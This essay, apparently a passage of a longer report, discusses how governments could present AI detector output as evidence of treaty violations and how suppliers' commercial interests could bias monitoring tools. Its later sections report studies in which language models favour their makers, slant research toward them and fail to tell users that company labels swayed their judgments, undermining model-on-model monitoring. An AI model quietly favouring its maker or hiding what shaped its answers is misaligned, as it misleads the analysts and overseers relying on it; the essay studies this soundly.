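On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs, some of which the United States had declassified for the occasion, according to PBS (2003). In *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003), the White House transcript, he warned that such pictures were "hard for the average person to interpret, hard for me". He also said he could not tell the Council everything the United States knew.

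One pair of pictures showed an ammunition depot at Taji. Powell said that four of its 15 bunkers held chemical weapons. His evidence was a security post and a truck, which he identified as a decontamination vehicle, beside one of the four. The second picture, taken on 22 December as UN inspectors' cars arrived, showed two bunkers with no such truck. Council members could see that the truck appeared in only one picture, but not what it was for. Powell also mentioned that the inspectors had found nothing at the depot, but he suspected that Iraq had been tipped off, reasoning by which no inspection could have cleared the site.

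Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, replied nine days later, when his teams had been at work for 11 weeks (Blix, 2003, *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*). He said the movement at the depot "could just as easily have been a routine activity", according to The Irish Times' *Blix doubts aspects of Powell presentation*. A longer extract from CASI, a British group that campaigned against sanctions on Iraq, adds that Iraq had declared the site and would have expected a visit. The two pictures were taken several weeks apart, but Powell had given the date of only the second, so a listener could easily have assumed that the truck had left that morning.

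Another picture, captioned in The White House's *Slide 25* (2003), showed cargo vehicles at a "transshipment point" in May 2002, again with a supposed decontamination vehicle. American analysts had seen similar scenes at about 11 sites. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, closely inspected the two sites with the strongest signs and found no chemical munitions at either. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. NGA re-examined its pictures of one of the sites, the Al Musayyib barracks, with the help of interviews with former commanders there, and decided that the pictures showed ordinary maintenance and supply work.

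The photographs were real, but analysts made two mistakes in interpreting them that matter for machine-derived evidence. The first was that the published judgment did not carry doubt forward through a chain of inferences. Analysts recognised a type of tanker truck that had accompanied Iraqi chemical weapons in the 1980s. They inferred that the trucks meant chemical weapons, that so many trucks meant the army already had them, and that Iraq must therefore have restarted production. If an analyst had been 80 per cent sure of each of these four steps, given the one before, she should have been only about 41 per cent sure of the last (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

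The second mistake was to conclude that truck movements had increased from March 2002 without properly accounting for the number of pictures. The United States had begun photographing Baghdad and suspected weapons sites much more often in the same month, and not all of the analysts fully understood this. Al Musayyib had not been a regular target before, so they had no earlier level of activity to compare with. A Council member would have come closer to the error by asking how often American satellites had photographed these places in 2001 than by studying the trucks.

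A detector makes this second mistake easier. If Veland scans twice as many images of Torvia this year, it will get roughly twice as many flags, even if nothing in Torvia has changed.

### What the accuser can disclose

Veland has four main choices, and can combine them.

| What Veland discloses | What other governments can then check | What Veland risks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the photograph | What the building looks like, and whether an innocent use would fit | Revealing how sharp its satellites' pictures are |
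| The detector's error rates | How much a flag should change their minds | Telling Torvia how often hidden sites escape |
| A rerun by a third party | Whether the score is genuine, and how innocent buildings score | A leak by the third party |
| The detector itself | How it responds to any image they choose | Letting Torvia test disguises before it builds |

A single picture can reveal a satellite's abilities. In 2019 President Trump tweeted a photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch, and amateur satellite-watchers worked out which American spy satellite had taken it. Commercial pictures avoid this problem. Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues point out in *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* that analysts who use no classified data can share their work more easily with allies "and even adversaries". But secrecy is not always the main obstacle. The National Security Archive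 counts more than seventy images of Iraq, most of them from satellites, that the United States released between autumn 2002 and April 2003.

A photograph on its own also doesn't show how Veland found the building. If the detector flagged 100 innocent factories and Veland shows the Council the most suspicious-looking one, the picture will seem like much stronger evidence than it is. Veland should at least disclose how many sites it searched and how many the detector flagged.

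**Error rates.** A false-alarm rate alone misleads people, as the search for hidden data centres showed. Other governments also need the hit rate, because the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate determines how much weight a flag deserves. Veland's detector flags 90 per cent of hidden data centres and 1 per cent of innocent sites, so a flag multiplies the odds that a site is a hidden data centre by 90.

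How much the flag proves depends on what a government believed beforehand. If it thought that five sites in 10,000 were hidden data centres, the probability that this building is one is still only about 4 per cent after the flag. If it already had good reason to put the chance for this building at one in ten, the flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:1, or a probability of about 91 per cent. Two governments can therefore reasonably reach opposite conclusions from the same honestly reported figures. The published rates would also have to come from tests on buildings like Torvia's, or Torvia's diplomats could dismiss them with some justification.

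A third party, such as a laboratory in a neutral country, could rerun the detector on the original image. Getting the same score would show that Veland had not invented it, but would not show that the building was an enrichment plant. A better test would mix the valley image with images of, say, 50 known food factories, some of them chosen by Torvia. If 12 of the factories scored above 0.72, the flag would be very weak evidence.

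The laboratory would have to keep the detector secure and limit the number of runs, because anyone who can score thousands of images can work out what the detector responds to. Governments have sometimes let an outsider see secret evidence in a similar way. The United States kept its satellite data on the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 secret, but gave the investigators a written conclusion and let a Dutch prosecutor see the material behind it. Other states then had to trust the prosecutor instead of the Americans, which would be easier for many of them.

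Handing over the detector would answer nearly every question about the score. It would also let Torvia test a thousand roof patterns on a computer and build the one with the lowest score. Replacing the detector afterwards might not help much, since a new one trained on the same pictures would probably share many of its weaknesses.

Veland could instead train a second detector on commercial pictures and publish it. This would not be the software that flagged the building, but if it also gave the building a high score, outsiders could examine why, with little harm to Veland's intelligence service.

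### "The picture is a fake"

Torvia might deny that the photograph is real. Governments have shown faked overhead images before. Russia's defence ministry used satellite pictures to blame Ukraine for the loss of Flight 17 in July 2014. According to Bellingcat's investigation, which Puccioni and Ashdown summarise, the pictures had been altered and were older than the ministry claimed. That November, Russian state television broadcast a supposed satellite picture of a fighter jet firing at the airliner, which bloggers quickly exposed as a composite. In 2017 the defence ministry offered "irrefutable evidence" that American forces were helping Islamic State, but one of the pictures came from a mobile-phone game.

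These fakes were crude. In 2021 Bo Zhao of the University of Washington and his colleagues used machine learning to generate satellite images of a Tacoma neighbourhood with the buildings of Seattle or Beijing. They could also train software to recognise their own fakes, but it may fail on images from a different generator, as detectors do on unfamiliar data.

Better fakes also make it easier for a guilty state to deny that genuine images are real. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend". The more often people hear that images can be forged, the more plausible the denial sounds.

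Forensic software does not answer such a denial very well. Part of Bellingcat's case relied on a technique that looks for uneven traces of compression in an image file, and specialists criticised it sharply. Bellingcat's comparison with dated commercial pictures of the same place was much more convincing, because anyone could repeat it. Researchers in Monterey later used different software and reached the same conclusion about the Russian images.

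Independent pictures are therefore Veland's best protection. By 2019, companies in eight countries, including China, France and the United States, operated nearly 50 high-resolution satellites, according to Puccioni and Ashdown. Torvia could hardly claim that all of them had faked the same hall. This works for a building that stands for years, but might not for trucks that were at a depot for one afternoon, when only one satellite was overhead. For those, a company could digitally sign each image when it arrives from the satellite. A valid signature would show that nobody had altered the file since.

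### "The model is biased" and "the site is innocent"

Torvia could accept the photograph but challenge the detector. Ulrich and colleagues note that people have less confidence in the results of data analysis when they do not understand the algorithm behind them, and the dispute over Iran showed how widely such doubts can spread without evidence. Veland could publish a heat map, but Torvia could fairly reply that the map might not reflect what the detector had computed.

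A claim of bias is easier to settle than a claim about an algorithm's hidden purpose, because both sides can test it. Torvia could give a third party pictures of 200 ordinary Torvian factories to compare the detector's scores for them with its scores for similar factories in Veland. If the detector flagged far more of the Torvian factories, Veland's published false-alarm rate would not apply to Torvia, but the test still would not show what was inside this building.

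An innocent state's best answer is to let inspectors in, so that they could walk through the hall in the valley and see fruit. It can still find it hard to clear itself. Iraq told the truth about having no stockpile, but it had destroyed its weapons without inspectors present and had lied to them for years. By Powell's account, Blix found Iraq's declaration of more than 12,000 pages rich in volume but poor in information. If Torvia had once hidden a laboratory, other governments would probably give a score of 0.72 more weight than it deserved.

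### Courts and fact-finding bodies

Few disputes over compliance reach a court, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The Court's judgments still show how judges weigh evidence that one government finds hard to obtain and another has reason to hide.

In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Britain had to prove that Albania knew about mines in its waters. The court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", because a state cannot easily collect direct proof on another's territory, but the inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Britain also refused to produce some naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the judges did not hold the refusal against it. Veland might likewise withhold its intercepts without this counting against it, but the evidence it did produce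 would have to be enough to prove the violation without them.

Satellite pictures were less well received in the Oil Platforms case, which the court decided nine months after Powell's speech. The United States had to show that Iran fired the missile that hit an American-flagged tanker in 1987. Its evidence included pictures of what it said were Iranian launch sites. The court found some of the evidence suggestive but held that the United States had not proved its case. In 2005, in a case between the Congo and Uganda, the court said it would be cautious about material that was specially prepared for the proceedings or came from a single source. A detector's flag that Veland produced with its own software to support its own accusation would be both specially prepared and from a single source.

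UN investigators have more specific guidance. Under the Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2020, people who investigate with public digital material should record where and when they found each item, preserve the original and document everyone who handles it. A detector's output would need the same treatment, along with a record of the model's version and settings, although the protocol is not about detectors.

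The newer guidance on AI comes mostly from outside disputes between states. In 2025 a committee of the US federal courts proposed Rule 707, which was open for public comment until February 2026. The rule would require machine output offered without an expert witness to meet the same tests as expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body in London, issued a guideline in 2025 under which arbitrators can make a party disclose its use of AI if that use may affect the evidence. Governments sometimes take disputes to arbitration, so the guideline could apply to them. Neither the rule nor the guideline binds the Security Council, which has no rules of evidence.

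### Tools that both sides accept

Much of this argument would be unnecessary if Veland and Torvia had agreed on the tool in advance. Baker and colleagues propose such an agreement for declared AI data centres. Both governments would vet the devices that record traffic between chips, and a small computing cluster that both had physically secured would analyse the records.

Nuclear disarmament offers a precedent for showing other states a result without the secret data behind it. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure a sealed container and show only a green or red light, so that inspectors could confirm that it held weapons plutonium without learning the weapon's design. The engineers had to reassure the warhead's owner that the equipment would not reveal too much, and the inspectors that the owner had not rigged it to show green.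 They built demonstration equipment, but the governments never put it into use.

To test a detector jointly, each government could contribute pictures of declared sites and innocent buildings, keeping back some that the other has never seen. Both would agree on a threshold after seeing the results, and neither could change the software alone. The test-ban organisation's member states already have something similar, since they all receive the same data and bulletins.

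But this arrangement suits places that a state has declared. Torvia would help to build the detector that searches for its secret sites and would know exactly what the detector missed, so Veland would be foolish to rely on it alone. Veland could still check its own secret detector's flags against the joint detector's, and take to other governments only the sites that both had flagged. This would leave out some real sites, especially well-disguised ones.

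The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues goes further and would create a shared technical body. One of the body's divisions would receive intelligence from member states and protect their secrets, but the body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. An American tip about a hidden Chinese data centre would therefore go straight to Beijing. The United States would presumably withhold its best evidence, leaving the body with intelligence that governments were willing to show their rivals.

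### A flag as a reason to look

A detector's flag is much easier to defend as a reason to visit a building than as proof of what is inside it. Göttsche and Glaser give software the same role in nuclear monitoring. Several governments responded to Powell's evidence in a similar way, asking for more time for inspections, and France proposed a stronger inspection system, according to the United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence* (2003). The United States and its allies invaded Iraq six weeks later.

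Requesting an inspection also requires less disclosure. Veland would have to give the location and enough evidence to show that it was not harassing Torvia, but it could keep the detector secret. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member could request a "challenge inspection" on the basis of credible information. The accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then others could watch it and search vehicles that left. Both sides would approve the inspectors.

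The draft allows at most 20 such visits a year in any one country, so the quality of the flags matters. Only four or five of the roughly 104 flags in the search for hidden data centres were correct, so 20 visits to flagged sites chosen at random would find fewer than one hidden data centre on average. If a careful analyst first cut the list to 14, inspectors could visit every site and find about four, along with ten false alarms. Ten wasted visits would annoy Torvia but do far less harm than ten false accusations in the Security Council.

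The draft's weak point is that a challenge inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council. The council at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council's members vote to stop it. Even with that easier rule, no state asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a request is itself an accusation and a visit that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser.

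The use of force does not require such agreement. If a state has "credible evidence" that another is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, the draft lets it sabotage or bomb the equipment as a last resort, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. The attacker has to publish a statement of its purpose and targets, but does not have to include its evidence. A government that could not get an inspection approved could therefore still attack based on a flag that nobody else had checked. Scher and colleagues could reduce this danger by allowing inspections over the accused state's objection and by requiring the attacker to show its evidence to the technical body.

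## What if the company that supplies the monitoring tool has a stake in the result?

A neutral laboratory could rerun Veland's detector and confirm the score, but Torvia's diplomats might still ask who made the detector. In nuclear safeguards, the supplier seldom has a stake in the result. Palantir's work for the IAEA drew suspicion because of the company's other customers, but Palantir has no enrichment plants of its own to declare. An AI agreement would restrict the companies that build the most capable models, and intelligence agencies already use those companies' models to read documents and draft text. The agreement would probably also count chips, and the largest maker of AI chips has written software that reports where its chips are.

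### Four interests

The companies have several interests, and each encourages a different mistake.

| Interest | Who has it | Mistake it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Being found compliant | Developers and data-centre owners whose own work the agreement limits | Misses at their own sites |
| Seeing a competitor accused | Developers with foreign rivals under suspicion | False alarms at the rivals' sites |
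| Selling more monitoring | Makers of detectors, audit firms | Exaggerating what the tools can find |
| Keeping access to government | Contractors of defence and intelligence agencies | Whatever conclusion the customer prefers |

The first interest matters most if an international inspectorate uses one company's model to check everybody, including that company. The second matters more in a dispute between two states, because American agencies would mostly use American models to help judge Chinese developers, and Chinese agencies would do the reverse.

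Companies have already made claims about chip smuggling that fit their commercial interests. In April 2025 Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back its Chinese competitors, and wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips to China, dismissed these stories as "tall tales". A government that relied on either company to estimate the scale of smuggling would have had to allow for that company's commercial interest.

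A supplier can bias a result without lying, because it often chooses the test images and suggests the threshold. For example, it could raise the threshold and truthfully advertise the drop in false alarms without mentioning the increase in missed detections.

### Contracts with defence and intelligence agencies

In July 2025 four American AI developers signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the Defense Department, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. They add that defence and national security agencies have reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies, including Google and xAI, on its classified systems. Jain (2026), in *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security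 Moment'*, names Nvidia among the suppliers in that month's deals, so the chipmaker also sells AI services to the Pentagon.

Amazon's cloud business has a similar double role, because it also runs data centres that an agreement might count. In June 2026 it announced $1 billion of credits for US intelligence agencies, according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. Credits make a service cheap to start using, and an agency finds it harder to leave once it has built its work around it.

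The companies that supply these tools want to stay in favour with the government. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies pitching safety ideas to keep getting federal contracts. Agencies still have good reasons to buy from these companies, and no public record shows that a supplier has altered an intelligence finding to please a customer.

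### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute showed what a supplier risks by disagreeing with a government customer. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

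The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply risk under two laws, and the company sued over both designations. In California, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked one of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company had no backdoor into models running on national security systems. Its technology was "no riskier" than any other black-box model, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

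In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. It had "no quarrel" with the Californian conclusions but found that the law it was applying required no bad motive. The decision depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera.

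The appeals court's reasons matter for monitoring tools from any company. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

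Neither court found that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. But any developer that trains a model influences what it will and won't do, for good reasons or bad. If a model refuses to translate a message, a compliance analyst can see that it refused. She would be much less likely to notice if it translated the message but ranked it slightly too low.

The dispute also complicates Scher and Thiergart's proposal to design AI systems that follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help break an international agreement. The Pentagon objected to a supplier's limits on two uses, and it might object at least as strongly to limits that a foreign government had helped to write.

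The CIA took the Pentagon's side, at least in public. In April its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency would not let private companies dictate how it uses their technology. The Decoder interpreted the remark as aimed at Anthropic. The position is understandable, since an intelligence service can't ask a company's permission in the middle of an investigation. But suppliers can also infer from it which kinds of objection are likely to be unwelcome.

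The contract was worth up to $200 million, less than half of one per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which the company put at $47 billion in May. But Anthropic estimates that the exclusion cost it billions in business, because contractors also had to stop using its products in their work for the Pentagon. The risk of losing even a fraction of that would give a supplier a strong reason not to tell a government that its accusation against another state looked weak.

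The government can also remove a tool abruptly. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched both off for all customers until the government relaxed the rules later that month. Parts of the NSA lost access to one of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). If Veland's analysts lost their model halfway through an investigation, they might have to finish with another that ranked the same messages differently.

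### Could a model favour its maker?

A model could favour its maker even if nobody at the company intended it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested for this favouritism in 21 language models from seven companies. They gave the models 206 negative news stories about the companies and asked questions in 25 standard forms, such as whether the article was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was. The researchers adjusted for some models being more positive about everything and some stories looking worse than others.

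The remainder was the extra favour each company's models gave their own maker. On the researchers' scale, 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the maker and entirely unfavourable ones about everybody else. The models from xAI scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. The researchers found no evidence of partiality for Google, Meta and Alibaba.

A single answer would rarely reveal a model's bias toward its maker. In one test, a DeepSeek model was shown an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and the model called the accusation an unsubstantiated claim by a direct competitor. OpenAI is a direct competitor, and a careful analyst might have written the same sentence. Detecting the bias requires checking whether the model makes such points more readily for its own maker than for other companies.

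The newest models were the least partial at all four companies. That could be real progress or coincidence, or the newer models may be better at recognising a test. Finke and Casper also can't tell whether the companies wanted this behaviour, caused it by accident or had nothing to do with it.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in work closer to an analyst's. A user asked for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid, duller one, and the researchers varied which companies were involved. One paper the models could cite argues that employees can make a dull job more interesting. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50 per cent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15 per cent when the user would have been leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper in terms more favourable to moving when the move was to Anthropic.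 Every Claude model tested favoured Anthropic on this task, while OpenAI's models showed no such bias and Google's leaned slightly the other way.

A drafting tool could tilt a compliance assessment by citing some accurate documents and leaving out others, and a reviewer who checked every citation would find no errors.

In another test, software agents picked the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but the researchers randomly labelled them as the work of four different models, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each label 25 per cent of the time. On mathematical questions, Anthropic's Claude Code chose answers labelled as an older Claude model 37 per cent of the time and those labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o 26 per cent. OpenAI's agent favoured its own company's label on a set of general questions but not on the mathematical ones. Neither agent told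 the user that the labels had affected its choices.

Betley and colleagues warn that such a bias would undermine the use of models to monitor other models. They also say that the effects are often small, and that the comparison between companies is unfair to Claude because they developed most of the tasks on Claude models first.

Part of the effect seems to come from what a model has been told about itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers added one line to the instructions telling a model, truthfully or not, which model it was. The models then strongly preferred the company behind the identity they had been given. An agency could easily remove or change that line, but nobody has shown that this would make a model neutral in compliance work.

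All these tests concern language models, and none involves an international accusation. A detector that scores roofs in satellite images has no information about its maker, so the maker's interests would affect its results through the training images, the tests and the threshold.

### Software that locates the maker's own chips

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could show roughly where its AI chips were. Customers could choose to install it, and it would estimate a chip's location from how long the chip took to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers.

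The method relies on the speed of signals in optical cable, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. A smuggled chip can delay its reply but can't make it arrive sooner than this limit allows. The weak point is the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart explain that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location, for instance by replying from a computer in Singapore while the chip runs elsewhere.

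Nvidia would know this system's weaknesses better than anyone else, and it would have reasons to play them down. Each missing chip it reported could lose it a customer and strengthen the case for tighter export rules. Making the software optional suits honest customers, but a smuggler would not install it.

The country under inspection might distrust the software for the opposite reason. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking functions or hidden access. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or "kill switches" and should not have them.

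The two governments could have Nvidia build the feature into the chip, because nobody else can, and have a body they both trust run the servers and keep the records. Nvidia would no longer control the results, but both governments would still depend on it for the security of the key. Scher and Thiergart also suggest testing models inside a protected area of Nvidia's chips, where only code that both sides have approved can run. Claims about where the chips are and what they are doing would then both depend on one company's engineering.

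### Auditors whom the company chooses

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Nvidia and Anthropic, signed a one-page White House accord, promising internal controls and an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and does not name the auditors or set standards for what they must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Each company is to find its own auditor.

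Auditors themselves see the problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need protection from being undercut by careless ones. Both pieces may well be right, but they come from people who sell audits and would gain from rules that made good ones compulsory, which is the third interest in the table.

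The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment with 473 of these factories. Under the usual arrangement, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the reported figures were just below it. For the other factories, the researchers chose the auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. They also had a second team repeat some of the measurements, and later linked the auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it's unclear from the experiment how much of the improvement was due to the change in payment alone.

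Credit-rating agencies provide a cleaner comparison. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, and Standard & Poor's did not follow until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it also started charging the companies, and then the gap disappeared.

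The failure of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis is better known but harder to interpret. The official American inquiry found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Fees may have encouraged those ratings, but the agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, so an agency with no stake in the ratings might have made the same mistake.

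An inspectorate for an AI agreement could copy most of the Gujarat arrangement. Companies would pay into a fund, the inspectorate would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. The auditors would also need the companies' records. In MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Bill Wright of the storage company Everpure says these should include the training data and how a model changed over time. Checking a detector of hidden data centres would be harder than measuring a chimney again, because the second team would have no true list of those sites to compare the results with.

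### Remedies on the supply side

The most popular remedy is to buy from several companies. After the Anthropic dispute, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single model, according to Defense One (2026). *White House AI Memo Hits Issues in Anthropic-Pentagon Feud* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that a draft White House memo advised national security agencies to use several suppliers. Doing so protects an agency from losing its only tool and helps to expose a model that favours its own maker, because there is no reason to expect the other models to share that bias. But if Veland bought five models from five Veland companies, all five might profit from an accusation against Torvia's developers, so agreement between their models would be weak evidence for it.

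Veland could use an open-weight model, whose trained numbers anyone can download. It could run the model on its own computers and keep the same version for years, and no company could withdraw or update it. Torvia could test it too. But the model would still reflect its maker's training. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, and those models were the second most partial in Finke and Casper's test.

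A government could own its model outright, but the Pentagon has had trouble securing intellectual-property rights in AI systems, including Maven, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Ownership would also leave the government with its own stake in the result. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, who must concur in American compliance judgments, also took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026. The new task force on AI is meant to keep America ahead in the technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If China were suspected of breaking an AI agreement, the same official would have a say in both the finding and the effort to keep America ahead.

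Testing for bias directly is cheaper than either. Veland could take 200 files about data centres, swap the company names, and check whether the model's ranking or draft conclusions changed. If a name is irrelevant to the question, removing it is better still. In the test with labelled answers, both agents became unbiased on the general questions when the researchers told them to load only the questions and answers. A vaguer request to load whatever was appropriate for a fair assessment worked for Anthropic's agent but not for OpenAI's. In much compliance work, though, the name is part of the evidence. For example, an analyst tracing diverted chips has to know who bought them.

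Disclosing the supplier's interests is easy, but it is a weak remedy on its own. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people estimate the value of a jar of coins. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid more if the other person guessed high suggested about $20, or about $24 when they also had to disclose how they were paid. The people they advised made some allowance for the disclosure, but not enough. Claude Fable 5 behaved similarly in the job experiment. When the offer came from Anthropic, it mentioned a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its answers but still slanted the research towards accepting.

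The companies can reply that outsiders do not know enough to build these tools or even to judge them. The dispute with the Pentagon gives this argument some support. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company could have corrected if officials had asked. The argument is stronger for chips, since only the manufacturer can build a secret key into the hardware.

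But outsiders measured the bias in these language models, mostly with only the access that any paying customer has. They could not find its cause, and Finke and Casper ask the companies to investigate and report. A government could likewise let the company build and repair the tool, but leave the test cases, the threshold and the results to people the company neither chooses nor pays.
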